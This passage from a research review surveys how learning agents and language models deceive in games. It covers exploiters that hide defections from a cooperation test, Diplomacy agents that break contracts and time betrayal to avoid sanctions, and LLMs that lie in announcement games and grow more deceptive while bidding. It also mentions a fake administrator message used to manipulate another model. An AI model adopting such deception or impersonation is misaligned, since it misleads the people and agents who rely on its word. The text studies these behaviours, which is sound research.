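3. It subtracts the second log-probability from the first. A clearly negative average means that the cooperative model fits too poorly.
4. It resamples the record many times and recalculates the average, to see how much the result depends on a few actions.
5. It finds the value below which a fraction q of these averages fall, and smooths this value over recent episodes. If the result is negative, it punishes for one episode of 20 rounds.

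A higher cutoff q makes the test more lenient. Ignoring the smoothing, if 80% of the resampled averages are negative, an agent with q = 0.55 or 0.75 punishes, but one with q = 0.95 does not.

Agents announce when they are punishing, and an agent being punished doesn't punish back. This prevents the cycles of retaliation that follow a mistake under plain tit for tat. An agent may alternate between cooperation and punishment, but its rule for switching between them stays the same.

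With q = 0.95, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and the coin-collecting game. They also punished a selfish learner effectively, though this left them with low payoffs too.

### How strict the test should be

Clifton and Riché built exploiters that simulate the test and defect only when they expect to pass it. This is deception, because the exploiter hides selfish moves among moves a cooperative learner might make. A cautious exploiter assumes a strict test, with q = 0.55, and a bold one assumes a lenient test, with q = 0.95. The table shows average payoffs over the first 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the LOLA experiment. The testing agent's payoff comes first. The honest learner also uses learning tit for tat, with q = 0.95.

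| Test | Honest learner | Cautious exploiter | Bold exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict, q = 0.55** | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.03, −1.41 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **Medium, q = 0.75** | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| **Lenient, q = 0.95** | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Against the lenient test, a cautious exploiter earned 0.05 a round more than the honest learner. The standard errors were as large as 0.1, so that gain could be due to chance. The bold exploiter gained 0.13 and reduced its victim's earnings by 0.30, but it earned only −1.81 against a strict test.

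A strict test also hurts honest learners. The honest learner in the table earned −1.38 against an agent using one, although it was trying to cooperate. The agent that falsely accused it did better than the −1 it would have earned from steady cooperation, probably because punishing means defecting against an agent that has agreed not to retaliate. False accusations could therefore be profitable, but the experiments included no agent that made them on purpose. When both agents used strict tests, each earned only about −1.2.

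Clifton and Riché treated choosing agents as a game between the people who deploy them. In its only equilibrium, the first person chooses the lenient test with probability 0.88 and otherwise the strict one. The second chooses a strict learning tit-for-tat agent with probability 0.88 and otherwise the bold exploiter. Their average payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, respectively. As in the inspection game, some exploitation remains because constant strictness lowers payoffs too much. But here the two sides choose only once, before play begins, so the mixture doesn't produce a cycle.

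The exploiters' advantage was temporary. Every combination of test and exploiter eventually reached mutual cooperation, with payoffs within 0.03 of −1 over the last ten episodes. Exploiters apparently learned to anticipate punishment, so their best opportunity is in a short relationship.

The method assumes that both sides have agreed on a welfare function and know each other's payoffs. If an agent could misreport its payoffs, it could shift the supposedly cooperative policy in its own favour, and the test would not detect this because the agent would then follow that policy faithfully.

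## Diplomacy agents that break agreements and agents that punish them

An agent that learns tit for tat has to work out from another player's moves whether that player is trying to cooperate. This is easier when players have agreed in advance what each will do, because a broken agreement is visible as soon as they move. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied such agreements in the board game Diplomacy. They built agents that negotiate agreements, agents that break them and agents that punish those who break them, and measured how often each kind won.

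### The game and the contracts

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling more than half of the provinces marked as supply centres. All players reveal their orders at the same time. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example of why players need each other. A unit in Burgundy and a rival unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in because they are equally strong. If a unit in Picardy supports the unit from Burgundy, the Burgundy unit gets in. The supporting unit can belong to another player, so players negotiate before each turn. Their agreements are not binding, so the negotiation is what game theorists call cheap talk.

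In the study, a contract restricts what two players may do in the coming turn. The agents used one of two protocols:

- **Mutual Proposal** offers only a peace contract. Neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once.
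- **Propose-Choose** lets each player offer every other player a contract that fixes all the orders both of them will give. Each player then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received. Two players have an agreement only if their choices match, so nobody has more than one partner per turn.

The partner always sees whether the other player kept the contract. In the earlier formula for concealed defections, this corresponds to q = 1.

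### How an agent values a deal

Kramár and colleagues started from an existing program that played Diplomacy without negotiating. It had learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. One of its neural networks proposes plausible orders, and another estimates each player's probability of winning from a given position. Both networks stayed fixed during the experiments. To value a contract, an agent samples orders the players might give, works out the resulting positions and averages its estimated chances of winning. It can't check every combination of orders, because a single turn allows at least 10²¹.

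Under Mutual Proposal, the agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if peace improves its own chances. Under Propose-Choose, it also considers what the other player would accept, so it uses the Nash bargaining solution. This selects the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains, each measured against what that player would get without the deal.

Suppose that, without a deal, player 1 would win with probability 15% and player 2 with probability 10%. The last column shows what changes if player 2 could reach 13% by making a deal with someone else.

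| Deal | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins | Product of gains | Product if player 2 has a 13% alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11% | 10 × 1 = 10 | player 2 refuses |
| B | 20% | 15% | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| C | 18% | 17% | 3 × 7 = 21 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The agent would propose deal B, or deal C if player 2 had the better alternative. It estimates these alternatives by simulating negotiations between all seven players over several rounds. A damping factor keeps the simulated players from switching back and forth between partners.

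Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding and mixed negotiators with agents that couldn't communicate. They ran 10,000 games with each mix. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the others under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

### Agents that break their contracts

The next experiments let agents break contracts. A simple deviator negotiates as before, then chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. It doesn't plan to exploit anyone and may keep a contract by accident. A conditional deviator assumes its partners will keep their contracts, then compares the best orders that respect its own contracts with the best orders overall. It breaks a contract whenever doing so looks even slightly better.

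Simple and conditional deviators both beat negotiators that always kept their contracts. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often, and simple deviators had a smaller but still significant advantage. In their introduction, Kramár and colleagues write that deviators using "simple algorithms", which describes both kinds, won almost three times as often.

These broken promises also count as deception. An honest negotiator plans its turn expecting its partner to comply, and the deviator gains because that expectation is false. Even the simple deviator gains this way, although it does nothing to create the expectation except agree to the contract.

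### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Both kinds of defender act like honest negotiators until another player breaks a contract with them, and then treat that player differently for the rest of the game. A binary negotiator shuns the deviator by refusing all further contracts with it. A sanctioning agent goes further and chooses orders that reduce the deviator's chance of winning. It maximises

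own probability of winning − α × deviator's probability of winning,

where α sets how much it cares about punishment. The experiments used α = 1.

Suppose a sanctioning agent can choose between orders that give it and the deviator a 20% chance of winning each and orders that give it 17% and the deviator 10%. An honest negotiator would choose the first. At α = 1, the sanctioning agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, so it scores the options at 0 and 7 and chooses the second. It gives up 3 percentage points to take 10 from the deviator, and it would accept any loss smaller than the one it inflicts.

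Shunning greatly reduced the advantage of conditional deviators and reversed it with some mixes of agents, but deviators still won more often when there were few binary negotiators. Sanctioning worked better. Once sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent. Neither defence puts defenders at a disadvantage among honest players, because they behave exactly like ordinary negotiators unless someone breaks an agreement.

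Shunning is a more credible threat than sanctioning. A victim loses little by refusing contracts with a conditional deviator, since the deviator will break them as soon as it benefits from doing so. Sanctioning can require orders that lower the victim's own chance of winning, so a player that wanted only to win would rather not sanction after a betrayal. Sanctioning agents always do because their rule requires it. Grim trigger doesn't have this credibility problem in the prisoner's dilemma.

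### Deviators that adapt to sanctions

Conditional deviators provoke sanctions early in the game for the sake of small gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a learned deviator, which keeps its contracts until the first turn in which two conditions hold:

- Breaking a contract would raise its chance of winning by more than a set threshold.
- A measure of possible retaliation is below a second threshold. This measure is either the winning chance of its strongest contract partner or the combined chances of everyone except the two of them, whichever is smaller.

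From then on, it behaves like a conditional deviator. The retaliation measure is low if the partner is too weak to do much harm. It is also low if the partner is strong but the deviator is its only serious rival, because the partner already has good reason to fight and betraying it changes little. An example is a game where the deviator has a 50% chance of winning, the partner 45% and everyone else 5% between them. If the deviator had 35%, the partner 30% and everyone else 35%, the measure would be 30%, and the deviator would have more to lose.

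Kramár and colleagues tuned the two thresholds by trying a grid of values, playing more than 40,000 games for each combination, with one learned deviator against six sanctioning agents. With the best thresholds, the deviator honoured 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. In the few games where it broke any, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose.

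An early breach gives the victim most of the game to retaliate, and a small gain can't make up for that. Near the end, a breach may decide the game, and the victim has little time or strength left to respond. Human Diplomacy players sometimes also wait, as did the senders who told the truth until the period that counted most. The learned deviator follows the same policy throughout, switching from honesty to deviation at most once per game and starting the next game honestly.

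The learned deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. This probably overstates what the breach achieved, because the deviator's conditions for breaking a contract are most likely to be met when it is already close to winning. Across all games, it won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. With seven players, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.3% for each opponent. Even that difference is uncertain, because chance alone could move the ratio of win rates by almost 3% in either direction over 40,000 games, and the deviator's thresholds for breaking a contract were the best of many that Kramár and colleagues tried.

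### Whether the sanctions would last

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium. A sanctioning agent could gain slightly by breaking agreements. It could also gain by dropping sanctions that hurt its own position, and sanctioning hurts it more when many agents break agreements. If enough agents stopped sanctioning, breaking agreements would become advantageous again. Even while everyone is honest, agents could lose their readiness to punish through drift, as tit-for-tat players can.

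Sanctions also benefit players who don't impose them. In the example above, the sanctioning agent gives up 3 points and the deviator loses 10, and the other five players gain all 13. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else punish the deviator.

The win rates come from games between agents of fixed types. The neural networks didn't learn during play, and the learned deviator's thresholds were tuned against opponents that never adapted to it. The claim that sanctions would gradually disappear is an inference from the incentives. Bachrach and Kramár say only that these incentives "can gradually erode cooperation". They don't say that deviation would later bring the sanctions back.

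A population of Diplomacy agents that break their contracts might not cycle back to honesty. Diplomacy has one winner, so if all seven players deviate, each still wins a seventh of the games on average, just as when all seven are honest. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection leaves both players worse off, which gives them a reason to restore cooperation. Suppose deviators always won twice as often as honest players who didn't retaliate. A lone honest player among six deviators would then win 1 game in 13, but could raise that to 1 in 7 by deviating too.

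Kramár and colleagues suggest having the same agents play several games together, or adding a system of trust and reputation. Either would give agents more to lose by breaking an agreement late in a game, because victims could still retaliate in the next one.

### Cicero

Meta's program Cicero, which also appeared in 2022, negotiates with people in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that it played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

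Cicero is honest mainly because of how it writes messages, not because it could be punished for lying. A planning program first chooses the orders Cicero intends to give this turn and the orders it wants its partner to give. A language model then writes a message to fit them, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor. Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the position but not the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues accepted that this honesty could reveal an attack to its victim, and used the filters to reduce that risk.

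Cicero's design doesn't guarantee that it keeps its promises. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, then plays the latest version. It can therefore break a promise that was honest when sent, if it changes its plan and doesn't tell the other player.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players broke commitments in 24 games between Cicero and humans, of which Cicero won 20. They used a program to extract commitments from messages and compare them with the players' orders. It flagged broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the program missed some others, so the comparison between Cicero and humans is more reliable than the rates themselves.

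Human players nevertheless thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, against 7.1% of the messages from other humans. They were poor judges of each other too. Of the 162 human messages they marked as lies, only five were among the 45 that the senders had marked as deliberate lies. If players acted on these suspicions, they would mostly punish honest players.

Humans admitted to 273 lies to Cicero, about 5% of the messages they sent it, compared with 2% of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues link this to a belief that Cicero doesn't hold grudges, which would fit the theory that people lie more when they don't expect retaliation. But players knew a computer was taking part and might simply have minded lying to it less. By the automatic count, humans also broke commitments to Cicero slightly less often than commitments to each other.

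Cicero won mainly through its tactics, so its success doesn't show that honesty helps an agent win. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of an average power added 2.8. Kramár and colleagues' agents gained far more from negotiating, but they could fix each other's exact orders by contract.

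Players can also commit themselves without words. Diplodocus, another Meta program, played a version of Diplomacy without messages. Zijlstra, a Diplomacy player interviewed in *AI Finds A Way*, said that Diplodocus's opening as Germany relied so heavily on one alliance that he still avoids playing it in full. Such an opening is a riskier signal than a promise because it leaves the player exposed if the alliance fails.

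### Language models without Diplomacy training

Cicero needed special training on human games, but general-purpose language models can now play and negotiate without it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that describes the board to a model in text. They tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the player's promises, and another checked whether the player's next orders kept them.

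The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. The table shows what share of each type of promise they broke.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

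Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of strategic understanding, since the models mostly kept the promises that restricted them least. But some of the betrayals may have been mistakes, because the promise count treats failure to act as a breach. A model keeps a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting another unit requires a correctly written order, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders that models wrote in the main benchmark. The judging was also uncertain, as three copies of GPT-4o agreed only moderately in a check on 50 messages and could all have made the same errors.

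These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.3% of contracts that the learned deviator broke or the 0.8% of messages in which Cicero appeared to break a commitment, because Kramár and colleagues counted formal contracts, Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, and Duffy and colleagues divided by promises. Still, the learned deviator's 99.7% rate of keeping contracts should not be assumed to hold for current agents, because it was tuned against six opponents that always punished a breach, and the language models had no such tuning. The four language models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

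Staying friendly with other players may also lower a model's score. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with them even as its army grew. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages. When the models could negotiate, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 tended to avoid taking territory from its allies.

Free-text negotiation also allows manipulation that the 2022 protocols ruled out. In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey, which every other power rated an enemy, and told it how to win them over. Lying persuaded a power to drop that rating in 11% of attempts, and a message disguised as an administrator's command did so in 31%. The target was always Mistral Small, so other models may be harder to fool. *Democratizing Diplomacy* gives no figures on how victims responded to broken promises, so it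 is unclear whether sanctions would make these models more honest.

Outside Diplomacy, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it was to their advantage. They did so less often when prompts prohibited breaches or gave them an incentive to cooperate because they would meet again. The agents often earned substantially less as a result, so whoever deploys them has a reason to leave such prompts out.

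## Language models that announce a move and then choose one

Language models' broken promises in Diplomacy were hard to interpret because a model could break one just by writing an order incorrectly. Simpler games avoid this problem. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents announce a move and then choose one in each of ten rounds. A move that differs from the announcement is a broken promise, though not necessarily deception.

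### How a round works

Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down the move it intends to make and what it will announce.
2. The agents make their announcements in turn, and each sees the earlier ones.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and its own plan, and then chooses its move.
4. All agents learn the moves and payoffs. Each writes a short assessment of every other agent and gives it a trust score from 1 to 5.

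The agents carry only these assessments into the next round. Their instructions tell them to maximise their own outcome but not how many rounds there will be, so they don't know which round is the last, when they could defect safely. The first-round instructions don't mention later rounds.

| Game | Choice | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | All diners split the bill equally |
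| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | Going is worthwhile only if fewer than half go |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | Everyone loses heavily if nobody volunteers |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large |
| Public goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | All share the pool, whether or not they contributed |
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | The reward depends on the lowest effort |

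Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick under 126 conditions. In 18 of these, all five agents used the same model, and the other 108 mixed two models. Each condition had 20 groups, which made about 126,000 moves in total.

### Four patterns over ten rounds

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. When all players in a group were the same model, GPT broke 15% of its announcements in the weakest-link game and 97% in the diner's dilemma. Claude's rate ranged from 0% in the weakest-link game to 62% in the volunteer's dilemma, and Llama's from 10% in the tragedy of the commons to 99% in the El Farol game.

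Shi and colleagues sort the changes over time into four patterns. The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke in selected rounds.

| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | GPT, diner's dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Stable | Llama, El Farol | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quick turn to honesty | Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
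| Quick turn to honesty | Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Quick turn to honesty | GPT, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Slow decay | Llama, weakest link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Slow decay | Claude, tragedy of the commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Increase | GPT, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

None of these patterns is a cycle, but two other cases come closer. In the volunteer's dilemma, Llama's rate fell from 98% to 41% after one round and then climbed back to 70%. In the El Farol game, GPT's rate in the last six rounds was 59%, 45%, 64%, 47%, 63% and 43%, and its payoffs were higher whenever the rate was lower. These swings could be the start of a two-round cycle, perhaps because a crowded bar gives everyone a reason to stay home next time. But each figure comes from only 100 moves, so chance could shift it by five percentage points or more, and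 six rounds are too few to establish a pattern.

Ten rounds are enough to show that a model can change its behaviour sharply without any training, as Claude did after a single round. They also make it unlikely that all groups go through a short cycle at the same time, but they can't rule out longer cycles. With a step size of 0.1, the learners in the inspection game need about 94 rounds to complete one cycle near the equilibrium. Averaging over 20 groups could also hide cycles that peak at different times, as it did for the learners with imperfect memories. A low rate of lying in round 10 might even be the low point of a cycle, since lying becomes profitable again only after the others have begun to trust.

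### Lying without defecting, and defecting honestly

In the diner's dilemma, each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment but pays only a fifth of the extra cost of 6, so switching gains the diner 3.8 whatever the others order.

GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements but earned 2.99 each. Their broken promises were therefore neither defection nor deception for gain. The agents gave each other an average trust score of only 1.07, even though all of them were cooperating.

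GPT's lies also gained it little. Its agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.17, and all of them ordered the expensive dish in every round. In Sobel's terms, a lie that nobody believes is not deception. Since these lies didn't change what anyone ordered, the payoffs gave the agents no reason either to stop lying or to continue. In the same game, Claude agents mostly stopped lying about their orders, but they kept defecting by ordering the expensive dish and also earned 2.00.

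The public goods game separates honesty from cooperation more clearly. The pool grows by half before the agents share it, so a group's average payoff is 5 plus half its average contribution. The contributions below follow from the payoffs Shi and colleagues report.

| Model | Broken announcements, first to last round | Average contribution, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% to 8% | 0 to 2.1 tokens |
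| GPT | 97% to 5% | 0.2 to 0.1 tokens |
| Llama | 89% to 90% | 2.0 to 0.4 tokens |

Only Claude became both more honest and more cooperative, and its agents' average trust score rose from 1.00 to 4.19. GPT learned to announce truthfully that it would contribute almost nothing. Llama kept lying at the same rate while its contributions fell.

The payoffs may help explain why Claude cooperated here but not in the diner's dilemma. Under grim trigger, an agent that withholds its tokens while the others contribute everything gains 3.5 once and then loses 2.5 a round, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 3.5/6, or about 0.58. In the diner's dilemma, the gain is 3.8 and the later loss only 1 a round, which raises the threshold to 0.79. However, the agents weren't told the chance of another round, which they would need for this calculation. In both games, an agent that retaliates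 by no longer cooperating also hurts everyone, including those who kept their word.

### Winners and losers in mixed groups

In groups that combined models, some agents often outscored others throughout the game. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 a round when it announced first, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

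We would expect these payoffs if the other four always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Each cheap order lowers Llama's payoff by 3.8 and raises each other player's by 1.2. Llama orders the cheap dish far less often with these players than with copies of itself, but the others still benefit when it does.

One Claude agent playing with four Llama agents earned 5.99, while each Llama agent earned about 1.95. If all four Llama agents had switched to the expensive dish, all five agents would have earned 2.00. The Llama agents would have lost nothing by retaliating, but they mostly went on cooperating. An opponent's ability to retaliate doesn't deter exploitation if the opponent never uses it.

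Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that Llama treats announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This would also explain why Llama did worse when it announced last and had heard everyone else. But in groups of only Llama agents, everyone ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, so they can't have been following each other's announcements. When one Llama agent announced first among four Claude agents, its orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, whereas Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. This more direct measure is also inconclusive, because some of those matches could be coincidence. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish and only partly gives up that tendency.

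Which model earns less can also depend on the mix of agents. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents, and Shi and colleagues don't explain this reversal in their discussion. A large gap in earnings can arise without exploitation. In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 a round among four Llama agents, who earned almost nothing. The Llama agents were staying home, so Claude had the bar to itself and its gain didn't reduce their earnings.

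Claude and GPT agents earned the same when they played the diner's dilemma together, because all of them ordered the expensive dish. Shi and colleagues report that both models lied about what they would order in the first round but announced it truthfully by the fourth, while trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. This can't be true of every mixed group, because agents that stopped lying after three of the ten rounds would have lied at most 30% of the time. When one Claude agent announced first among four GPT agents, Claude lied an average of 44% of the time and GPT 66%. Where trust did rise, it reflected reliable announcements rather than cooperation.

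### Why a written plan is weak evidence of intent

Shi and colleagues used the private plans to check whether agents had written down in advance that they would break their announcements. GPT had done so for almost all its lies in the diner's dilemma, but for only 4.5% of those in the volunteer's dilemma. There, it usually planned and announced the same move, then changed it after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT was learning to let others volunteer. If so, it didn't benefit, since its average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last.

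A written plan doesn't establish what caused the later move. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model generates the plan as text, which need not reflect the computation behind its choice. The model must also state its intended move and its announcement separately, which may suggest to it that the two could differ. The instructions describe the final choice as private, although every agent learns it at the end of the round. The model sees its plan again just before it chooses, so it may follow the plan simply because it has just reread it.

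Researchers could test whether the plan reflects a stable intention by hiding or altering it before the last step. If the model still made the move it had originally planned, the plan would be better evidence of such an intention. If the move changed with the text, the plan would be working as an instruction to the model and would be weaker evidence of what the model had been going to do.

### Threats that agents don't carry out

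An agent in the diner's dilemma can't punish one liar without hurting everyone at the table. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, developed at a workshop in June 2026, in which agents can choose whom to attack. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini each control industry and military forces, and each has about five neighbours. An agent that attacks a neighbour with a smaller force takes over some of that neighbour's industry. Industry and military forces also use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out.

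In some versions of the game, agents declare each turn whom, if anyone, they will attack on the next turn. Bhandary and colleagues count any mismatch between the declaration and the next turn's action as a lie. By this measure, 44% of declarations were lies when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% when they explicitly allowed it. The table breaks these figures down by form of lie, with the rates for bluffs calculated by subtracting the other two forms from the total.

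| Form of lie | Declaration | Action | Permission not given | Permission given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Will attack | Attacks nobody | About 26% | About 30% |
| Diversion | Will attack one neighbour | Attacks another | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | Will attack nobody | Attacks | 2% or less | 2% or less |

Some of these mismatches were probably not deception. An agent may declare an attack in good faith, then call it off because the target has strengthened its forces, or switch targets because another neighbour has become weaker. The low rate of backstabbing is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents declared peace, since only agents that declare peace can break that promise.

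Bhandary and colleagues also gave some agents a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The summaries reduced backstabbing but left the overall rate of lying about the same. The share of the biosphere left at the end was also higher with summaries than without them, at 54% compared with 40% when agents had no permission to lie, and 61% compared with 46% when they did.

Bhandary and colleagues suggest fear of retaliation as one possible reason why agents avoided the kind of lie that leaves a victim least prepared, but they didn't test whether victims attacked neighbours who had betrayed them. They also report totals over whole games, so their results don't show whether individual agents alternated between honest and false declarations.

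### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can make agents more deceptive when they revise their strategies. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played the client, who chose a winner based on the bidders' claims but couldn't check them. A second copy of GPT-4o saw the true profiles and counted false statements, but didn't influence the choice.

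After a bidding session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote the text instructions that guided its strategy. The table shows the results when the instructions did not specify whether deception was allowed. A turn counts as deceptive if it contains at least one deceptive claim.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Deceptive turns, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 52%, 68% |
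| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 54%, 70% |

After the revision, all six models won more often and deceived in more of their turns. They had already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before it, so they became more deceptive rather than switching from honesty to deception.

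Lying may not explain the higher win rates, because the revision could also have improved other parts of the bids. In a separate comparison, Ying and colleagues told some agents to favour honest strategies when they revised. These agents also won often, and Gemini won every contract. However, Gemini and Kimi still made more than five deceptive claims per session after this guidance, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision, though they concentrated them in fewer turns. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would do.

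Agents guided towards deception carried their success over to new scenarios more reliably than those guided towards honesty. Qwen and Gemini won in all nine new scenarios after guidance towards deception, while Qwen won in about two-thirds of them after guidance towards honesty, a difference of about three wins.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't test this. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group using another strategy can't spread among those who use it. Testing this would require adding a few honest bidders to a population of deceptive ones and running repeated rounds of selection. In the experiment, each agent revised its instructions only once. Deception also doesn't always help in a competitive game. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found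 that impostors in *Among Us* mostly relied on vague statements, which rarely improved their chances of winning.

### Would a lasting opponent make the difference?

Some agents became more honest in Shi and colleagues' games, while bidders in the other experiment became more deceptive, possibly because they faced no lasting opponent who could retaliate. The two experiments also differ in other ways that could explain the contrast.

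| | Announcement games | Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears the lie | Players who return for all ten rounds | A client choosing a winner |
| Whether the lie comes to light | Yes, after every round | Not to the client |
| Possible cost of a lie | Lower trust and later defection | None |
| Opportunities to adjust | Nine | One |
| What changes | Notes about the other agents | The agent's own instructions |
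| Lying at the start | 0% to 100%, depending on the game and model | Some falsehood in 84% to 98% of sessions |

The announcement games give only limited support to the retaliation explanation. GPT kept lying in the diner's dilemma although the same opponents saw every broken announcement, so facing the same opponents repeatedly was not enough to make it honest. Claude became more honest in that game without earning more, and the other agents ordered the expensive dish whether it lied or not, so lower payoffs after lying can't explain the change. Claude may have responded to the record of broken announcements, or decided that further lies were pointless because nobody believed them.

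In the bidding game, by contrast, a believed lie could win a contract, and the client never discovered it. This is the q = 0 case of the earlier formula for concealed defection, in which no amount of patience deters a defector. Repeating the game with the same client would not help if the client still couldn't discover the lies. The client's inability to check claims is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as the lack of a continuing relationship.

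To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to change one condition at a time in the bidding game. The client could return without learning which claims were false, learn this but never meet the bidder again, or learn it and return. Agents would also need to revise more than once to show whether they eventually reversed course. The memory condition in Bhandary and colleagues' game is the closest available comparison, because it adds a record of past lies while leaving the opponents and the ability to attack unchanged. That record reduced betrayal after a promise of peace but not lying overall, which suggests that reputation may discourage particular lies without making agents generally honest.

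### Unforgiving players

Retaliation sustains cooperation only if the retaliator can also forgive mistakes. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a player that defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. The players exchanged no messages, so the defections were open rather than deceptive.

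GPT-4's behaviour resembled grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, but the evidence doesn't establish that GPT-4 was following such a rule. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first. Constant defection is profitable against a player who never retaliates. It was also the standard equilibrium prediction, because the game had a known end after ten rounds.

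When Akata and colleagues added to GPT-4's instructions that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it returned to cooperation in the third round. This gave GPT-4 another explanation for the other player's early defection. Similarly, how much one lie damages a sender's reputation depends on what the receiver believes.

Other early models were also slow to forgive in some settings. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models, including Llama 3, rarely defected first in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But against opponents that defected at random most of the time, they often retaliated and seldom returned to cooperation. Two such players could cooperate for a long time, then switch to defection after one accident and never complete the cycle back to cooperation.

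### Mechanisms that sustain cooperation

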